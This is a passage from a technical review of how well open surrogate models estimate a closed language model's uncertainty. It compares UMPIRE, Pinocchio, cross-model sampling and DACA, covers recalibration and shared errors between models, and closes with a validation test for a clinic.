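| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.860 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.840 |
| BakLLaVA-v1 | 0.863 | 0.724 | 0.840 |

Q depends heavily on the choice of proxy, but U hardly does, because the variation in U comes from the target's answers and most capable models can recognize that variation. For the last three proxies in the table, adding Q made the score worse than U alone, another case where one signal was too weak for its weight in the mixture. A user who doesn't know how well the proxy matches the target may do better with U alone.

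A poor match can also worsen calibration. Without graded answers, the ECE was 0.026 when the target read its own samples and as high as 0.206 with a proxy. Recalibrating on 20% of the questions reduced the ECE to between 0.022 and 0.052 for all the proxies.

With a mismatched proxy, most of UMPIRE's signal comes from U, so the method is closer to self-consistency than to a second opinion from another model. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect wrong answers that a model repeats with high probability. Q could still rise if the proxy assigns the repeated answer a low probability, but U would be at its lowest, and they don't test whether Q would rise enough to compensate.

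### What each mixture costs

Generating answers from the target is usually the main expense for a user of a closed model, especially if the target reasons at length before each one. The last column below uses invented prices of 1 for an answer from the target, 0.05 for an answer from an open model and 0.01 for a single pass in which an open model only scores text.

| Method | Answers from the target | Work for open models | Cost per question |
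|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence with tie-breaking or mixture | 1 | 1 scoring pass | 1.01 |
| Cross-model disagreement, 1 sample per model | 1 | 4 answers | 1.20 |
| Cross-model disagreement, 2 samples per model | 2 | 8 answers | 2.40 |
| Mixture with self-consistency | 5 | 1 scoring pass | 5.01 |
| UMPIRE, 5 samples | 6 | 5 scoring passes | 6.05 |
| Self-consistency alone, 10 samples | 10 | none | 10.00 |
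| UMPIRE, 50 samples | 51 | 50 scoring passes | 51.50 |

Lau and colleagues generate UMPIRE's extra answer, the one the user receives, separately at a low temperature. They used 50 samples per question for their GPT-4o results, but fewer may be enough. With LLaVA-1.5-13B as its own proxy, the AUROC on VQAv2 was 0.849 with two samples (0.56 seconds per question), 0.867 with five (1.04 seconds) and 0.876 with 50 (8.38 seconds).

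The table leaves out the cost of keeping the open models available. On a single graphics processor, Hamidieh and colleagues took 244 seconds to draw ten samples per question from one model. Drawing two from each of five models took 392 seconds because each model had to be loaded in turn. Running the five models in parallel took about 78 seconds but used five processors. For a clinic that asks only a few dozen questions a day, renting that hardware could cost more than several extra answers from the target.

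## When does uncertainty fail to transfer between models?

A surrogate that works on one set of questions can fail on harder questions, in an unfamiliar field, or with a different target model. Sometimes only its probabilities are off, and recalibrating on a small number of graded answers can correct them. Recalibration can't help when the surrogate's scores no longer reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones, or when it assigns high confidence to the same wrong answer the target gives.

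### Hard questions

When Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio, they also tried sampling an open stand-in, Qwen3-VL-8B, instead of the closed targets. They drew five answers to each question from the stand-in and computed two scores for 1,376 text answers: the stand-in's semantic entropy, and a version of self-consistency that measures the share of its answers that match the target's. The AUROCs were 0.467 and 0.466, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random scores.

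Transfer may have failed because the questions were far too hard for a model with 8 billion parameters, so its guesses varied for reasons unrelated to where a stronger model fails. But sampling the target itself worked hardly any better. With ten answers per question on a similar set of hard benchmarks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.514 for Devstral 2 24B and 0.558 for Granite 4.1 30B. It was also close to chance for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.489). Drawing 40 answers from Llama instead of ten made no difference. The same code gave 0.740 on TriviaQA, so a programming error is unlikely.

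Hayes and colleagues identify two causes. A model can repeat the same wrong reasoning in every sample, which makes a wrong answer look reliable. The auxiliary model that groups answers by meaning also fails on long answers, because it was trained on pairs of short sentences. It separates equivalent versions of the same correct solution and groups together different wrong solutions that look alike.

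Both problems can affect a surrogate. The self-consistency score also required the surrogate's text to match the target's exactly, which rarely happens with long answers, so the scores of 0.467 and 0.466 don't show how much of the failure came from using a different model. Comparing only the final answers would be a fairer test. Cross-model sampling worked well in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

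Hayes and colleagues also argue that sampling methods can be worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on some hard benchmarks. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.352 and self-consistency 0.347, but both figures rest on only three right answers. Semantic entropy's 0.404 on LiveBench is stronger evidence because Llama got 53 of 100 questions right, but it is still less than two standard errors below chance.

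Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.811 on the same Llama answers. Some of this comes from differences between the seven benchmarks, since a score that used only the original targets' accuracy on each benchmark would have reached about 0.73. Within a single benchmark, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.745, but was only 0.583 on ChemBench and 0.598 on GPQA. Training helped most on mathematics and reasoning, and much less on the specialized science closest to the physician's question.

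### New subject matter

Zhu and colleagues found that their question-only probes transferred poorly between datasets, and they recommend them only for questions like those used in training. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) cites five earlier studies that found the same weakness in probes on the hidden states a model produces while answering. This suggests that much of what such probes learn is task-specific.

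A correctness model that reads the answer did better. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs on eight models' MMLU answers and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, as good as the 0.895 of a correctness model trained on TriviaQA itself. Its ECE was much worse, at 0.105 against 0.023, but recalibrating on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 graded answers, reduced it to 0.031. Xiao and colleagues conclude that correctness prediction generalizes better across model families than across datasets, though in this test the new dataset hurt calibration but not ranking.

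Hayes and colleagues report almost no loss in ranking either. They divided Pinocchio's 20 benchmarks into four groups of five and trained four versions, each with one group left out. AUROC averaged 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest.

How Hayes and colleagues chose the groups may partly explain the contrast with Zhu and colleagues. When they left out MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, two similar sets stayed in the training data, as did the image version of Humanity's Last Exam when they left out the text version. In a stricter test that left out whole domains, the AUROC was lower than on unseen target models, and recalibration corrected the probabilities but could not restore the ranking.

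Pooling benchmarks also makes transfer look easier. One of the omitted groups combined two benchmarks on which the targets got 74% and 88% of questions right with three on which they got 17% to 28% right. Using only a benchmark's accuracy as the prediction for each of its questions would give an AUROC of about 0.80 on this group, compared with Pinocchio's 0.885. Pinocchio had not learned these accuracies in training, but much of a question's difficulty can be inferred from its style and format. Comparing the AUROC within each benchmark, with and without that benchmark in the training data, would show more clearly how much is lost by omitting it.

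The surrogates also differ in their inputs and training data. A probe that receives only the question learns which kinds of questions the target gets wrong, and this pattern may not hold on a new dataset. A surrogate that also receives the answer can check it against its own knowledge, which helps on any dataset that this knowledge at least partly covers. Pinocchio also learned from many benchmarks at once. None of these studies varies the input, the number of training datasets and the similarity of the test questions separately, so it is unclear which affects transfer most.

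In the test furthest from Pinocchio's original field, Hayes and colleagues used it to judge whether each of 3,750 generated images matched its text prompt, and its AUROC was 0.736. After further training on this task, it reached 0.953 on images from a generator that was not in the training data. Training on graded examples from a new field can therefore restore the ranking, which recalibration cannot do.

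### New target models

Pinocchio's average AUROC was 0.814 on thirteen models that were not in its training data, compared with 0.862 on those that were. Among the thirteen, AUROC ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which was released after Pinocchio was trained. Training on models from the same developer did not guarantee good transfer, since the training data included two Anthropic models and none from Google.

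The choice of training models made a large difference. Hayes and colleagues compared three training sets on eleven of the unseen models:

| Training models | Average AUROC on eleven unseen models |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Kimi 3 | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 0.778 |
| The same five, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 0.814 |

Weaker models may make kinds of mistakes that are rare in the strongest models' answers, which would explain the jump from 0.649 to 0.778 better than more data would. Hayes and colleagues add that older models differ in both knowledge and wording. More data is an unlikely explanation because the four strongest models supply 19,505 responses in the full training set and GPT-5-mini only 4,584, and in a separate experiment 5,000 responses were enough for most of Pinocchio's performance.

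Eight of the thirteen unseen models are open, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the averages weight weaker targets heavily. A surrogate trained only on strong models might do better than 0.649 on a new strong model. For a user whose target is always a leading closed model, adding weaker models to the training data may therefore help less than it does on average in the table.

An earlier experiment with three training models shows the value of variety for each target separately. The scores in the first column come from training only on answers from whichever of the other two models worked better.

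| Target | Trained on the better of the other two | Trained on both others | Trained on all three, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.741 | 0.877 | 0.882 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.715 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.776 | 0.790 | 0.873 |

For the two GPT models, adding a second source nearly made up for having no answers from the target, but for Qwen3.5 most of the gap remained. Training on two models also means training on more answers, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the variety of sources.

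Xiao and colleagues found no loss on two unseen models. Their correctness model had an AUROC of 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, while separate correctness models trained on each target's own answers reached 0.853 and 0.876. Both tests used MMLU questions, so only the target model was new. Hayes and colleagues also kept the same benchmarks when they tested their thirteen models. Neither study measures the effect of changing the model and the type of question together, as happens when a clinic adopts a new model and uses it for a new specialty.

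### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A surrogate can rank a new target's answers well and still give probabilities far from how often those answers are correct. Hayes and colleagues measured this for four open models that were not in Pinocchio's training data. They fitted each recalibration on 100 graded answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

| Target | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
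|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

A likely cause is that these targets are right less often than the models in the training data. A surrogate learns how often answers are right as well as what separates right answers from wrong ones. If only the first of these changes, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

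corrected odds = odds from the surrogate's score × (new target's odds of being right / training models' odds of being right)

Suppose 53% of the training answers were right, as in Pinocchio's test set, and the new target gets only 21% right, as Llama 3.1 8B did on the hard benchmarks. These accuracies correspond to odds of about 1.13 and 0.27. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.27 / 1.13, or about 0.95, which gives a probability of about 0.49 that the answer is right. The correction multiplies every answer's odds by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

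This correction requires only an estimate of the new target's accuracy. Platt scaling can also stretch or compress the scores, which helps if the surrogate's evidence is weaker for the new target than it was in training.

Recalibration also worked on new subject matter. In the experiment with omitted domains, recalibrating on about 100 graded answers from the new domain reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression. Platt scaling did better here, unlike in the table. Isotonic regression has more freedom to fit the 100 answers, including their noise, so it is worth comparing the two methods on separate answers.

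### Errors that both models make

A surrogate's uncertainty can't reveal a closed model's mistake if the surrogate is confident in the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model repeats a wrong answer, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

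These errors occurred across different prompts. The participants wrote their own prompts, and several often received the same question. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it. In an exploratory check with three Claude models, Ding found that GPT and Claude chose the same wrong options more often than their general preferences for each option would predict, at least for the two smaller tiers of models.

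Part of this apparent confidence came from the position of the options, which a user can detect by asking the question again with the options reordered. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% without reasoning. The full GPT-4.1 was not prompted to reason, so its 48% may overstate the problem for current models that reason by default.

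A user of a surrogate needs to know how often two models are wrong when they agree. The 2023 results allow a rough estimate for GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their accuracies and the correlation between their records imply that both were right on about 52% of questions and both wrong on 19%. If they chose the same wrong option in 60% of the joint errors, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, they agreed on a wrong answer in about 11% of questions. About 18% of the answers they agreed on would then be wrong. If each model had instead picked its wrong options at random, about 11% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

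Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. A surrogate that scores a leading closed model by whether their answers agree can make both kinds of error.

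Some apparent model errors come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on each of six more. At least some of this agreement came from flawed questions. When several confident models all contradict the answer key, the key may be wrong, and checking it first helps avoid counting correct answers as mistakes.

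Trained surrogates also make confident errors. Pinocchio gave a score above 0.9 to 48 wrong answers, out of 1,953 answers in its test set. Almost half of the 48 came from four benchmarks with images, where the target had written a plausible answer that didn't match the picture. Well-written text may have caused these errors, rather than a false belief that both models hold, but the score misleads the user either way.

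Switching surrogates doesn't help with errors that all the available models share. To catch these errors, the physician needs a source other than a language model, such as a drug-interaction database or a pharmacist.

### When the surrogate prefers a different answer

When the two models give different answers, the surrogate's confidence in its own answer does not estimate the probability that the target's answer is right. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the problems this causes when a surrogate's probabilities guide the recalibration of the target.

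Models trained only to predict text tend to have well-calibrated probabilities, while later training to follow instructions makes models overconfident. A surrogate without that later training can therefore help correct an overconfident target model through temperature scaling, which divides the target's logits by a number τ before the softmax. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The simplest approach picks the τ that brings the target's probabilities as close as possible to the surrogate's, averaged over many ungraded questions.

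When the surrogate and the target favor different answers, τ is pushed too high. Suppose the target's logits are 4 for "no, the drugs don't interact" and 0 for "yes", which gives "no" a probability of 0.98. The surrogate gives "no" 0.3 and "yes" 0.7. Dividing the target's logits by τ can lower its probability for "no" toward 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match to 0.3 is 0.5, which requires an infinite τ. If the target's two logits were swapped, a τ of about 4.7 would match the surrogate's probabilities.

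Luo and colleagues state that τ becomes infinite on any question with k options where the surrogate gives the target's answer less than 1/k of the probability. The claim always holds with two options, but with four it has exceptions, such as when the surrogate's favorite option is a close second for the target. Still, a moderate number of disagreements between the models can make the target look much less reliable than it is.

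Their remedy, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), leaves out the questions on which the models disagree. The loss for a question is

L(τ) = 1[same answer] × Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ(τ))

where pᵢ is the surrogate's probability for option i, qᵢ(τ) is the target's probability after scaling, and 1[same answer] is 1 if the models prefer the same option and 0 otherwise. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

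On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B as the surrogate, to 0.080 with Llama 3 8B, and to 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B. The best-calibrated surrogate gave the best result, but all three removed most of the calibration error without any graded answers. On MMLU with open targets, DACA did about as well as temperature scaling fitted on a small set of graded answers. For example, DACA reduced the ECE of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, and temperature scaling with graded answers reduced it to 0.097.

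Even when the two models agree, the surrogate's confidence can be too low for the target, because the target's agreement is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the surrogate is calibrated and gives "yes" 0.7, and a target that is right 80% of the time also says "yes". If their errors are independent, the odds that "yes" is correct are 7/3 × 4, or a probability of about 0.90. If the target makes the same mistakes as the surrogate, its agreement is no extra evidence and the probability stays at 0.7. Most pairs of models should fall in between, so DACA may leave a strong target slightly underconfident.

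DACA also needs the target's probability for each option, which GPT-4o's API provided but the APIs for many current closed models do not. A user with text-only access could apply the same idea to the target's stated confidence, matching it to the surrogate's confidence only where the two models agree, though Luo and colleagues do not test this.

τ can be fitted without the disagreements, but the answers on which the models disagree still need a score, and a low score is not always right. In the rough estimate for GPT-4 and Llama 2, GPT-4 was right in about 59% of the cases where the two disagreed. A simple agreement score gives every such answer zero, whereas an answer-aware surrogate with graded training examples can learn how much weight to give its own disagreement.

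### Does agreement in predictions imply agreement inside?

Two models may give the same answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely an open model's predictions and reasons match those of a closed one. It covers eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs return no token probabilities.

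The main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 questions, the researchers computed the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to the probability of "false". They then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. They compared pairs of models by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight-line fit to the other model's values explains.

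The table gives the median r² for pairs of an open and a closed model.

| Questions included | r² of log-odds | r² of changes when a sentence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

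The two models' log-odds seem to agree well over all questions. Much of this agreement comes from both being positive when the answer is "true" and negative when it is "false". Among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right, the surrogate's log-odds explain less than a fifth of the variation in the target's. So if the surrogate is 95% sure of its answer to one of these questions and 75% sure of its answer to another, that is only weak evidence that the target was also surer of the first.

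The low figures are partly due to selecting questions that both models get right, which cover a narrower range of log-odds. They also don't prove that a surrogate is bad at predicting errors, since it can help a user judge whether the target is right even if its confidence differs from the target's hidden confidence. The results do undermine the idea that a surrogate's confidence measures the target's uncertainty.

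Internal similarity was even less useful for predicting which sentences affected the answers. The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention to a sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much removing that sentence changed another model's answer. A surrogate can therefore attend to a passage much as the target does and still base its answer on different parts of it.

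Explanations transferred better when one sentence in the passage strongly supported the surrogate's answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to guess which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where this support was strongest, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict whether its explanation would transfer.

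Agreement in predictions still helps in choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, pairs with more similar log-odds also tended to respond more similarly when a sentence was removed (rank correlation 0.94). Chlenski and colleagues recommend using agreement as a first screen and then testing the surrogate directly for its intended purpose.

### A test to run before relying on a surrogate

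The direct test of confidence estimation is whether the surrogate identifies the target's mistakes on the user's own questions. A clinic could collect 300 questions its staff have asked, including difficult ones, record the target's answers and have a pharmacist grade them. It would use 100 graded answers for recalibration and the other 200 for testing. All answers to the same question should go into the same set.

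The precision of the test depends mainly on how many questions the target gets wrong. If the target gets 80% of the 200 test questions right, it makes 40 mistakes, and an AUROC of 0.75 has a sampling error of roughly 0.04. If it gets 95% right, it makes only 10 mistakes and the error is roughly 0.08, so the clinic should grade more answers before trusting the result.

The surrogate then has to outperform simpler alternatives on the same 200 answers, including the target's stated confidence and the target's average accuracy on each type of question, such as dosage or interactions, estimated from the first 100 answers. If the surrogate has a high AUROC overall but not within each type, its estimates may only reflect which types are hard. To check whether a difference between two scores is more than noise, the clinic can draw 200 answers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recompute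 the difference, and do this a thousand times. If the surrogate scores lower than an alternative in more than a few percent of the draws, the evidence for it is weak.

The clinic should also review each wrong answer, especially those with the highest surrogate scores, because a good average can hide a few dangerous errors. If it plans to accept answers scored above 0.9 without a check, the test must include enough of them to support that decision. If the test includes 60 such answers and all are correct, their true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or about 14% if there are only 20.

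The results point to different remedies. The second and third rows follow the advice that Hayes and colleagues give to users of Pinocchio.

| Result on the test answers | What to do |
|---|---|
| The surrogate ranks answers no better than the cheap alternatives | Use the best alternative, or try a surrogate from another model family |
| The ranking is good but the probabilities are off | Recalibrate on the 100 answers set aside, then check the ECE on the other 200 |
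| The ranking is worse than in published tests | Grade more answers and fine-tune the surrogate on them |
| The surrogate is confident in many of the target's mistakes | Keep an independent check on high-scoring answers |

The test needs repeating when the provider changes the target model, which can happen without a new model name. Chlenski and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite five times and got identical outputs. But the changes they measured when removing sentences had a correlation of only 0.925 with those from a run about two months earlier.
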